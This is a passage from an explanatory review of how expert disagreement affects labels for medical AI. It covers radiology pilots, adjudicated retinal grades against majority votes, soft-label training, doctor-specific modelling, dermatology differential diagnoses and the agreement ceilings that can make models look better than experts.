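The study gives a good account of how experienced doctors came to doubt a published score, but it is weaker evidence that lost know-how caused the tools to fail. The researchers observed one department, and the managers proposed their explanations after seeing the results. The published summary of the five evaluations lists the developers' scores but no scores from the pilots, so readers cannot tell whether the bone-age tool's score fell from 0.989 to 0.95 or to 0.70. The researchers also reported in their 2021 paper that none of the tools met expectations, but wrote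 in a 2023 article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, that "several" did extremely poorly.

The mammogram tool is the hardest case for the argument. Its developers used biopsy results, which are outcome labels, so errors in expert opinion cannot have entered its training through the labels. The hospital then tested it mostly against one radiologist's diagnosis, which was a worse yardstick than the developers' own. Suppose the tool is right about 95% of women and the radiologist about 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

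0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%

of cases. The pilot would then credit the tool with 81.5% accuracy, and even a flawless tool could score only 85%. Some of the disappointment at Urbanside may therefore have come from the hospital's labels, whatever was wrong with the tool. This supports the general warning against treating expert labels as truth, but it also means that the pilots cannot establish how bad the tools were.

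A rival explanation is that the hospital's patients or scanners differed from those in the training data. The managers contrasted the clean research images used to build the brain-tumour tool with the messier scans they worked with. A tumour outline that includes half the scalp also supports this explanation, since neuroradiologists all agree that the scalp is not part of the tumour. American rules at the time made such problems hard to fix, because any change to an approved tool required new approval.

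A change of setting can cause trouble even when the reference labels are good. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated a Google mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, while the first human reader caught 43.7%, and it was only slightly worse than that reader at clearing healthy women. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found a shift in the data and had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a case.

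This kind of shift can leave an AUC unchanged. If a different scanner raises every patient's score by 0.1, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUC is the same, but a fixed threshold flags more healthy women. Urbanside scored its pilots with AUC-like measures, so a uniform shift would not have lowered the results. A difference in the images would have lowered them only if it changed the patients' ranking.

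Urbanside could have told the two explanations apart by having its radiologists and the developers' radiologists label each other's X-rays. If Urbanside's radiologists had relabelled a sample of the developers' bone X-rays and the tool's score had fallen, that would have pointed to a difference in standards. If the developers' radiologists had labelled Urbanside's X-rays and the score had still fallen, the images or the patients would have been the more likely cause. The researchers don't describe doing this.

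### Putting the missing evidence back

Experiments can measure what a reader or a model gains from the withheld evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the clinical history added, with an AI system's predictions added, and with both added. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. In one version, radiologists judged the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers.

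The clinical history improved the radiologists' judgements on average. In the paper's example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more probable if there is no cough. A radiologist who labels the X-ray without the history can't take this into account.

"Improved" here means closer to the average opinion of five chest specialists, who had also read the history. If a misleading note pushed the participants and the specialists in the same direction, that would count as an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues chose this standard because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and because doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

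The AI system in the experiment had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays without any clinical history. Developers often leave the history out because large collections of written notes are expensive to prepare. In the United States, somebody has to check the notes by hand to remove details that identify patients. The system was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A model may therefore do at least as well as most experts even when its training data lacks evidence that helps them.

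In the experiment, radiologists supplied the history while the system read the image, but the AI predictions brought no improvement on average. This was because radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The predictions helped when the system was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

None of the 324 patients had earlier X-rays, so the experiment cannot settle the complaint about the mammogram readers. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) comes closer, although it tested a model rather than human readers. The model was given the current mammogram and up to four earlier, negative ones. Its AUC ranged from 0.764 to 0.770 depending on how many earlier images were included, and was at most 0.674 with earlier images alone.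 The developers concluded that the current image carries most of the information and that earlier ones can add a little. However, the 95% interval around the best score ran from 0.709 to 0.834, which is too wide to establish a small gain.

This suggests that the missing films may have harmed the tool's performance less than the managers thought, but it does not show that radiologists benefit as little from them. A model can receive two images and still not learn to compare them as an experienced radiologist does.

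Experience may also affect how much a reader needs the history. In a small study of cancer imaging, *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (2022), clinical information helped a trainee more than two experienced radiologists. The study had only one trainee and few patients for each type of tumour, so the difference could easily be specific to these readers. If it holds more widely, withholding the history would do the most damage in projects that employ junior labellers to save money.

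### Experts as data collectors

The doctors at Urbanside had the standing to question a tool's labels and reject the tool. Experts who produce labels often have much less influence. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources, where the experts included farmers and radiologists. The developers tended to treat these experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repeatable tasks. When the data was poor, developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them.

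That response can remove know-how from a data set. A radiologist who refuses to label a mammogram until she has seen last year's film is doing her job properly, but she is slow and breaks the project's rules. A manager who sees only her output cannot easily tell her from a careless worker, and stricter rules will make both produce the same kind of label. However, the interviews were with developers, so they are better evidence of how developers regarded the experts than of how good the experts' work was.

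Others had warned that a project can extract community participants' knowledge while giving them little say, especially when its main goal is performance. Díaz and Smith extend this warning to specialists. But developers who value their experts can still lose some of what those experts know. In a project described in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the developers valued their experts and let them contribute at their own pace through a simulator, but the experts found that its short written answers could not fully express their reasoning about teaching.

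Records can also mislead when experts keep their know-how to themselves. Lebovitz and colleagues describe salespeople who kept relying on their own judgement and used a new predictive tool only for show. Data from this token use further trained the model and made it look legitimate, and the company eventually laid off the entire sales staff.

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want developers to bring in experts as technical partners who help design the data set and the model. In the mammogram study, a radiologist in that role could have objected to the missing films before anyone read a case.

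## Retinal photographs graded by several ophthalmologists

Urbanside tested its two breast tools mostly against one radiologist's diagnosis, so nobody could see where a second radiologist would have disagreed. Researchers at Google collected several doctors' grades for many photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Those grades let them study what happens when a developer reduces several opinions to one.

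### The grading scale

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but it remains a leading cause of blindness. They screen for it with photographs, which they commonly grade on a five-level scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. If the only sign is a red dot that the doctor judges to be a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, the case is mild. If the doctor decides that the same dot is a small bleed, the case is moderate. Patients with moderate or worse disease need to see a specialist, so the line between mild and moderate matters most.

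Doctors apply this scale inconsistently. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded a photograph again later matched her first grade 70.7% of the time. Doctors therefore disagreed with themselves about two-thirds as often as with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement does not come from different standards.

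### What discussion caught and votes missed

For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) asked three retina specialists to grade 1,813 photographs independently. The specialists then discussed each photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. The team could then compare this process, called adjudication, with a majority vote by the same three people.

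The majority vote and the grade agreed in adjudication differed on 113 photographs, about 6% of the total, and the agreed grade was higher in 97 of them. Adjudication found 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of these, and the majority vote caught 88%, so relying on the vote would have left 25 patients unreferred. The vote also labelled 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy.

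A majority vote can miss a lesion that a discussion would find. Suppose each of three doctors has a 40% chance of spotting a faint microaneurysm, independently of the others. At least two of them will spot it 35% of the time, so the majority does slightly worse than one doctor. But at least one will spot it 78% of the time, and in a discussion she can point it out to the others.

Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases where their majority vote differed from the agreed grade. In 69 of these (36%), the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm. In another 39, the doctors differed over whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and the ophthalmologists had usually graded too high. In 30, they differed over whether a mark was a microaneurysm or a bleed. The two groups also had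 different training, so not all of these differences arose because the ophthalmologists voted while the retina specialists discussed their grades.

In discussion, the specialists found differing standards as well as mistakes. When judging macular oedema, a related condition, some had counted fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the protocol allowed. They also found that the written definitions did not settle some borderline cases, such as whether a photograph with many bleeds was moderate or severe, and they agreed on sharper definitions. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

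The agreed grade is still an opinion. Krause and colleagues did not compare it with an outcome label, such as later loss of sight, and they scored each specialist against a standard she had helped to set. But if a specialist misses a microaneurysm and everyone accepts it once a colleague points it out, it is hard to see the miss as a legitimate difference of view.

### What the adjudicated grades did for the model

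Krause and colleagues trained a network on about 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades. Specialists adjudicated a further 3,737, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and the team used these only to choose settings such as image resolution and network type. The final network reached an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, compared with 0.942 for an earlier Google model.

The team said the small adjudicated set made this improvement possible. It probably helped, but the new network also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design. The team did not repeat the tuning with majority labels, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from adjudication. They also left training on adjudicated grades for later work.

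The benefit for testing is clearer. The earlier model had received images 299 pixels wide, in which a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 pixels wide, it fills about seven. When the team tested how well networks detected mild or worse disease, the higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 on adjudicated grades but by less than 0.01 on majority labels. This is probably because the majority had missed many microaneurysms, so a network that found them was marked wrong. A developer with only the majority labels could reasonably have decided that sharper images were not worth using.

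The majority labels mainly hid improvements in detecting the faintest signs of disease. For moderate or worse disease, higher resolution alone improved the AUC by 0.026 on the majority labels and by 0.018 on the adjudicated ones.

### Keeping track of who gave each grade

A vote count also discards which doctor gave each grade. A grade of "moderate" from a cautious doctor who often grades high is weaker evidence than the same grade from a doctor who rarely does. Guan and colleagues tested whether a network could use this information, with 126,522 training photographs and 54 doctors who had each graded only some of them.

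Their baseline network learned the average of the doctors' opinions on each photograph, which is a soft label. For the second network, they gave each of the 30 busiest doctors a separate output and pooled the other 24 into one more. All 31 outputs shared the same image-processing layers. For a photograph graded by a set of doctors I, training reduced

Σᵢ −log pᵢ(lᵢ), summed over the doctors i in I,

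where lᵢ is the grade doctor i gave and pᵢ(lᵢ) is the probability that her output assigned to it. Doctors who had not graded the photograph did not affect the sum. For a new photograph, the network predicted what all 31 would say and averaged the predictions.

The team then learned a weight for each modelled doctor. For each photograph, they combined the predictions of only those modelled doctors whose real counterparts had not graded it. They adjusted the weights until these combined predictions matched the grades from the doctors who had. This gives less weight to unreliable doctors and more to doctors whose mistakes differ from everyone else's.

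On 3,547 test photographs with adjudicated grades, the baseline gave the wrong grade 23.83% of the time. Modelling the doctors separately reduced this to 21.86%, and weighting them reduced it to 20.58%, or about 115 fewer wrong grades than the baseline. Letting the weights vary between photographs did not help. The team also trained the baseline on labels from an established method, which estimates each doctor's reliability and uses it to produce one cleaned label per photograph. This reduced the error by only 0.09 percentage points. The doctors' identities were therefore useful mainly when the network had them during training.

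In the same experiments, the team trained one version of the baseline on the five grades and another on a yes/no label for moderate or worse disease, then tested both on the yes/no question. The five-grade version had an AUC of 97.11%, against 95.58% for the yes/no version. With both set to catch 97% of the cases that needed referral, the five-grade version correctly cleared 80% of the remaining patients and the yes/no version cleared 63%. On these measures, training on five grades instead of a yes/no label made more difference than modelling the doctors did.

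### Predicting where doctors will disagree

A developer can train a network to predict disagreement between doctors instead of resolving it. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* to identify patients who would benefit from a second doctor's opinion. For more than 20% of the photographs in their main data set, at least one doctor's grade called for referral and another's did not.

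They measured disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to a photograph would differ:

U = 1 − Σ p(c)²,

where p(c) is the share of doctors who chose grade c. If everyone agrees, U is 0. If half the doctors choose one grade and half another, it is 0.5.

Raghu and colleagues proved that training a network on the grades and computing U from its output overestimates disagreement when the doctors have information that the network lacks. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical-looking photographs, but the doctors can also read their records. All the doctors call the first group healthy and the second diseased. A network that receives only the photographs will correctly assign "diseased" a probability of 0.5, and U computed from that is 0.5. The doctors never disagreed, so the correct value is 0, which a network trained on U itself would learn.

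The team therefore trained networks to predict high or low disagreement directly. The best of these had an AUC of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best network of the other kind. The advantage was small but consistent, and it held on a separate set in which each photograph had an adjudicated grade and typically more than ten individual ones. The task there was to predict which photographs an ordinary panel would get wrong, meaning that most individual grades would differ from the adjudicated grade. The direct method reached 81.0% and the other 79.0%.

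A doctor can use such a prediction without knowing whether the disagreement is signal or noise. In either case, a second opinion is worth having when colleagues tend to disagree about similar photographs.

### How a majority vote changes the lesson

Most developers do reduce the votes to one label, and doing so changes the probabilities a model learns. Suppose each doctor who looks at a certain kind of photograph has a 0.7 chance of calling it diseased. A network trained on single votes from many such photographs learns to output 0.7. If the developer first takes the majority of five independent votes, the label is "diseased" whenever three, four or five doctors say so. The probability of this is

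10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837,

and the network learns 0.837 instead. More voters make the difference larger.

| Chance that one doctor says "diseased" | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.846 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.983 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | above 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | above 0.999 |

The network has learned to predict what a panel would decide. Its yes/no answer is the same as before, but its output is overconfident as a prediction of what one doctor would say.

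Whether 0.837 is also overconfident about the disease depends on why the doctors disagreed. If the photograph is ambiguous and 70% of patients with photographs like it are ill, the right output is 0.7. But suppose half of all patients are ill and each doctor is right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Then a vote of four to one for disease means the patient is ill with probability 0.93, so a model trained to reproduce the vote share of 0.8 would be underconfident. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs that specialists later agreed were healthy. The original doctors had all called the first healthy but gave the second a wide range of grades.

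### When to train on every vote

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out mathematically when the discarded votes matter. For a large number of cases with m votes each, they compared fitting a simple classifier to every vote with fitting it to only the majority labels. In their model, a labeller says "diseased" with probability σ(θ·x), where x is a list of the case's features, θ·x is a weighted sum of them, and σ is a curve that turns the sum into a probability. A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, and the cases with that sum form the dividing line between the two categories.

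The analysis makes several assumptions:

- There are only two categories.
- All labellers use the same weights θ, so they agree on where the dividing line is, though some may be more reliable than others.
- Their votes are independent once the features are known.
- The part of the features that bears on the answer varies independently of the rest, as it would if every feature followed its own standard bell curve.
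- The number of cases is very large.

Suppose first that the developer fits a curve of the right shape. With m labellers, using every vote gives well-calibrated probabilities, and the variance of the estimated dividing line falls in proportion to 1/m. With majority labels and features that follow a bell curve, the variance falls only in proportion to 1/√m. Twenty-five labellers would cut the variance to a twenty-fifth of its single-labeller value if every vote is used, but only to very roughly a fifth with majority labels. The fall is slower because a large panel's majority is almost certain except very close to the dividing line, so most majority labels give little information about exactly where the line is. Majority labels also inflate the weights by a factor that grows like √m, which is the overconfidence shown in the table above.

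If the curve has the wrong shape, majority labels are the better way to find the line. The variance of their estimate still falls in proportion to 1/√m, while the method that uses every vote soon stops benefiting from extra labellers, because they don't reduce the error caused by the wrong curve. Both methods would still find the line with unlimited cases. The probabilities learned from majority labels remain overconfident, so majority labels are robust only for the yes/no answer.

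A developer who receives only majority labels can't easily correct the overconfidence. Cheng and colleagues proved that different underlying probabilities can produce the same majority labels if the number of voters and the shape of the curve are unknown. Someone who publishes a data set could at least record how many people voted. A developer who has every vote can estimate each labeller's reliability and then fit the classifier to all the votes, which restores the faster 1/m rate if the estimates are good. The doctor weights in Guan's network serve a similar purpose.

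Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, give advice that seems to conflict with this. They found that keeping votes separate is better when labellers are few or make many errors, whereas in the analysis by Cheng and colleagues the advantage of separate votes shrinks as the task gets noisier. The two teams mean different things by noise. Wei and colleagues assume that every case has one true label and that labellers get it wrong at a fixed rate, however hard the case is. If that rate is 10%, the majority of three is wrong only 3% of the time, so voting cleans the data well. If it is 40%, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time, and the developer has replaced three votes with one label that is hardly more accurate than any of them. Cheng and colleagues assume that labellers err most on cases near the dividing line.

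Retinal photographs don't fit either account exactly. The assumption of a fixed error rate fails because a faint microaneurysm is harder to see than a large bleed, and the assumption of a shared dividing line fails because the specialists use different rules.

### Soft labels on everyday material

Soft-label training puts every vote into one target. If a share p(c) of labellers chose category c and the model gives it probability q(c), training minimises the cross-entropy

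H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) log q(c).

This equals the average of −log q over the individual votes, so minimizing it is the same as training on each vote separately, provided every case has the same number of votes. It can also be written as H(p) + KL(p‖q). The first term is the entropy of the votes, which does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the vote shares and is zero only when they match.

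With the three pneumonia votes from the earlier example, minimising this loss leads a model to output one third, while training on the majority label pushes its output towards zero.

Researchers have mostly tested this on everyday material, where they can collect many votes per case. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 50 labels for each. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences, and 100 people judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

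Cheng and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10H. On the full set they saw little difference between training on every vote and training on majority labels, because the labellers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. They then selected 441 images on which at most 90% of the labellers agreed, and found that using every vote gave lower classification error and better calibration. They found the same on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of two similar bird species with 39 labels each. Both tests are small, and the team chose the 441 CIFAR-10H images because the votes on them were split.

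In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on a harder subset of CIFAR-10H, ChaosNLI, and POPQUORN, which contains ratings of how polite a text is. They kept a large pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds.

| Data set | Cases | Votes per case | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
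|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 3,113 | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 3,700 | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, harder images | 1,103 | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the model's predictions closer to the human votes on all three sets, but improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues say in their abstract that the KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but their results give falls of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Some reduction was to be expected, since soft-label training directly minimises KL divergence. The team compared only two kinds of training, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the gain a developer could get by training on majority labels and scaling down the model's confidence afterwards.

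Singh and colleagues also checked whether the models were most uncertain where people disagreed most. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the model's output rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. This result is some evidence on whether language models can reproduce human disagreement, because the fixed network in this experiment was an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. The small classifier recovered only a little of the pattern of disagreement from those numbers, even with 100 votes per pair to learn from. They left models that generate text for later work, so the experiment did not test whether a chatbot could stand in for a varied panel of people.

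### From lay labellers to doctors

The BlueBirds labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The tasks in CIFAR-10H, ChaosNLI and POPQUORN don't require professional training either. The arithmetic of majority voting is the same for doctors, but vote shares are less certain to be a good target for a medical model, because the adjudication sessions showed that many of the doctors' disagreements were mistakes. If a third of the doctors overlook a microaneurysm, a model that outputs two thirds has learned how often doctors overlook it. When people rate politeness, there may be no correct answer for them to miss, and the spread of opinion is arguably what a model should learn.

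In the retinal experiments, Guan and colleagues improved on soft labels by keeping the doctors' identities, which shows that a network can use information about which doctor gave which grade. They did not train a network on majority labels for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much worse a majority vote would have been.

Experts are also expensive, and most photographs in Raghu's main data set had one to three grades. Suppose 70% of doctors would give a photograph one grade and 30% would give it another. Two doctors will agree 58% of the time, and three will all agree 37% of the time, so many disputed cases look clear. With n doctors, the standard error of the estimated split is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 0.26 for three doctors and 0.065 for fifty.

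Raghu and colleagues measured the effect on real grades. They ranked the photographs in the adjudicated set by how far each one's full set of individual grades was from its adjudicated grade, then tested how well the grades of a few randomly chosen doctors could reproduce that ranking. The correlation was 0.46 with two doctors, 0.59 with three and 0.68 with five, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures overstate how well small panels would do in practice, because the team used the adjudicated grade to compute the panels' rankings, and a hospital with only three doctors' grades would not have it.

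However, their network also reached 0.68, although it had learned from photographs with only a few grades each. It could do this because it pooled many similar photographs, which partly cancelled out the chance errors in individual votes. A few votes per case can therefore be enough to train a model on disagreement, but far too few to show how disputed a particular case is. Having so few votes is a bigger problem in testing, where a developer may have to score a model against disputed labels one case at a time.

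### Whether to keep the disagreement

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022), a researcher in language processing, makes the general case for keeping disagreement. She argues that developers wrongly assume one correct answer at every stage, from collecting data to training and testing. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. She cites a study of sentence pairs that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. Some developers discard disputed cases, which wastes data and, according to evidence she cites, can make a model worse.

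She recognises that some variation is error, such as a slip of attention, and calls separating error from genuine disagreement an important open challenge. This matters for medicine because her argument is strongest for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, where no further evidence would show that one labeller was mistaken. She also notes that training directly on uncombined labels had shown more promise for images than for language, and that the evidence was scarce.

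The case for cleaning labels is strongest when labellers can be wrong about something definite. A patient either has a microaneurysm or doesn't, and a screening service has to decide whether to refer her. The majority vote by Krause's specialists would have missed 25 patients who needed referral, and soft labels would have made most of those misses look like legitimate doubt. But these results support discussion, or a better test, more than majority voting, because a vote cleans the data only when most of the voters are right and leaves no record of the cases where most are wrong.

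Plank's main practical request is that researchers release each person's labels along with the combined one, even if only for part of the data. This takes little extra work once the labels exist. Cheng and colleagues make the same request, noting that a developer can always clean the labels later. Recovering individual labels from cleaned ones is often impossible. When Cheng and colleagues looked for large data sets to test their theory, they found that the creators of ImageNet, a well-known image collection, no longer had the individual labels used to build it.

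Keeping the votes does not preserve the reasons for them. In their discussions, the specialists identified the dust spots, the overlooked microaneurysms and the differing rules, but the grade in the data set was still a single number from the five-level scale. Krause and colleagues recovered some of those reasons only because they had a specialist review the 193 disagreements and write down a likely cause for each.

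## Skin conditions on which dermatologists disagree

Each doctor in the retinal studies chose one of five grades for a photograph, but a dermatologist looking at a rash or a lump has hundreds of conditions to choose from. She often records a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could explain what she sees, with the most likely first. She may also rate her confidence in each, for instance from 1 to 5. Such a list preserves much of the doubt that a single label leaves out, but developers usually remove that doubt when they reduce several dermatologists' lists to one reference condition for scoring a model.

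### From six lists to one condition

In an example from *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023), six dermatologists listed possible conditions for the same patient.

| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical naevus | |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Melanocytic naevus, melanoma, bruising (tied) | |
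| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma, skin tag (tied) | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic naevus |

A naevus is a mole, a haemangioma is a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma is a dangerous cancer.

Developers first reduce each dermatologist's confidence values to a ranking, because one dermatologist's 4 may be another's 2. They then give each dermatologist's first condition a weight of 1, her second 1/2 and her third 1/3, add up the weights for each condition and divide by the total. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) uses similar weights and splits them evenly between tied conditions. With ties split this way, haemangioma gets 2.83 of the 8.67 points in the table (33%) and melanoma gets 2.33 (27%). The reference condition is therefore haemangioma,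 although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed haemangioma.

The weights can even select a condition that nobody thought most likely. Suppose three dermatologists each put a different condition first, and all three put eczema second. Each first choice gets 1 point and eczema gets 1.5, so eczema becomes the reference.

Developers also decide whose lists count. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) describes an earlier project in the same line of work, in which dermatologists took a test of 147 cases. Only those who scored above 60% against the combined opinion of three experienced colleagues could help set the reference. The developers chose a low threshold to leave room for disagreement on complex cases. The test probably kept out careless labellers, but it may also have kept out some who had good reasons to disagree with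 those three.

### Scoring against a range of answers

Stutz and colleagues treat the shares of 33% and 27% as an estimate that a different six dermatologists might have changed. Their method works as follows:

1. For each case, they draw 1,000 alternative sets of shares that are compatible with the dermatologists' lists.
2. In each set, they find the condition with the largest share. The fraction of sets won by the most frequent winner is the case's annotation certainty.
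3. They check whether the winning condition is among the three that the model listed. The fraction of sets in which it is, averaged over all cases, is the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

In symbols, for N cases,

adjusted accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ P(top condition of λᵢ is in Cᵢ),

where λᵢ is a random set of shares for case i and Cᵢ is the model's list.

The team had two ways of drawing the shares. The simpler one uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw sets of numbers that add up to 1. It centres the draws on the original shares, and a setting called reliability controls how much they vary. In the example above, melanoma overtakes haemangioma in about 40% of draws with a reliability of 10, and in about 1% with a reliability of 1,000.

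The other way, the Plackett–Luce model, assumes that a dermatologist writes her list one condition at a time, choosing each from those not yet listed with probability proportional to its share. If haemangioma's share is 0.5 and melanoma's is 0.3, she writes haemangioma and then melanoma with probability 0.5 × 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The method uses the lists to infer the shares that could have produced them.

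The team compared two models on this patient. Model A listed atypical naevus, haemangioma and melanocytic naevus. Model B listed haemangioma, melanocytic naevus and melanoma. Both are right when scored against haemangioma alone. Under the Plackett–Luce version, B still scores 100% but A scores only 70%, because A left out melanoma. Under the Dirichlet version, B scores 99% and A scores 52%.

Stutz and colleagues then tested four classifiers that chose among 419 conditions. At a medium reliability, annotation certainty was well below 1 for at least a quarter of the cases. Top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which a model's three best guesses include the reference condition, varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Scoring against a single reference condition typically gave a higher figure than the adjusted accuracy. When the team required a classifier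 to name exactly the two or three conditions with the largest shares, accuracy fell much further and the ranking of the classifiers changed, so a developer choosing between them could pick a different one.

Some of the disagreement might have been over names for similar conditions that a doctor would handle the same way. To test this, the team grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk. Certainty rose on average, but the risk level remained very uncertain for many patients.

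The size of the correction depends on the reliability setting, and nobody knows the right value, so the team reported results for a range of values. Annotation certainty measures doubt about which condition leads, not doubt about the patient's diagnosis. If a thousand dermatologists split 60 to 40 between two conditions, annotation certainty would be close to its maximum, even though 400 of them had chosen the other condition.

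### Accuracy when the panel is split

Rikhye and colleagues sorted cases by how far dermatologists agreed. They tested a model on patients whose doctors at Stanford Health Care had asked a dermatologist for an electronic consultation. Three other dermatologists later reviewed the photographs and a structured medical history, and their lists determined the reference condition. The team scored both the model and the original Stanford dermatologist against it. These are the results for photographs taken in a clinic:

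| First choices of the three reviewers | Share of cases | Model's top-3 accuracy | Stanford dermatologist's top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 29.5% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Two agree | 29.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None agree | 40.7% | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The dermatologist led by ten points on unanimous cases but had no lead on the most disputed ones. On photographs that patients took themselves, the lead shrank from 23 points to 11. Disputed cases are probably harder to diagnose, and their reference diagnosis is also less certain, because a different panel might have chosen another condition. Both would lower the scores, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

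The share of disputed cases is uncertain. The patient counts printed beside the percentages imply complete disagreement on 22% of the clinic cases, while another table in the paper gives 39.2%. The error margins on the accuracies fit a group of about 600 patients, which supports the figure of about 41%.

### The scoring ceiling

Suppose that 60% of dermatologists would diagnose condition X from a certain photograph and 40% would diagnose Y. Two dermatologists chosen at random would agree, by both saying X or both saying Y, with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always outputs X would agree with a random dermatologist 60% of the time. It would therefore appear to outperform the experts by eight percentage points, though it has no more information about the patient than they do. No system can exceed 60% agreement on this photograph, because 40% of dermatologists would reject X and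 60% would reject Y.

More generally, if a share p(c) of experts choose condition c, two experts agree with probability Σ p(c)², and the ceiling for a model is the largest p(c). The ceiling is never below the experts' own rate, because

Σ p(c)² ≤ max p(c) × Σ p(c) = max p(c).

This can hide serious errors. Suppose experts are unanimous on half the cases in a test and split 60 to 40 on the other half. Two experts will agree on 100% of the first half and 52% of the second, or 76% overall. A model that gets 94% of the unanimous cases right and always picks the more popular answer on the rest will agree with an expert on (94 + 60)/2 = 77% of cases. It appears slightly better than an expert, yet it misdiagnoses 6% of the patients whom every expert would have diagnosed correctly.

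The ceiling changes if developers score models against a majority vote. In the earlier table, five such voters choose X about 68% of the time, so a model that always says X scores 68%. A single expert matches the majority only 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 54% of the time. Majority voting widens the model's apparent lead over a single expert from 8 points to 14.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use a simpler model, in which an expert's chance of matching the majority label equals the share of the panel that voted for it. An expert with a 0.6 chance on each case will almost never get at least 80 out of 100 right, and one with a 0.9 chance almost always will. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists, using three other radiologists as the experts. The table gives the average accuracy of those three and the accuracy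 of Google's Gemini 3.

| Finding | Panel split 3–2 | Panel split 4–1 | Panel unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 66% / 63% | 79% / 72% | 98% / 91% |
| Lung opacity | 62% / 59% | 83% / 82% | 96% / 89% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 67% / 62% | 90% / 77% | 98% / 72% |

The radiologists' accuracy was close to the prediction, and they outperformed the model most clearly on cases where the panel had been unanimous or nearly unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever experts score poorly.

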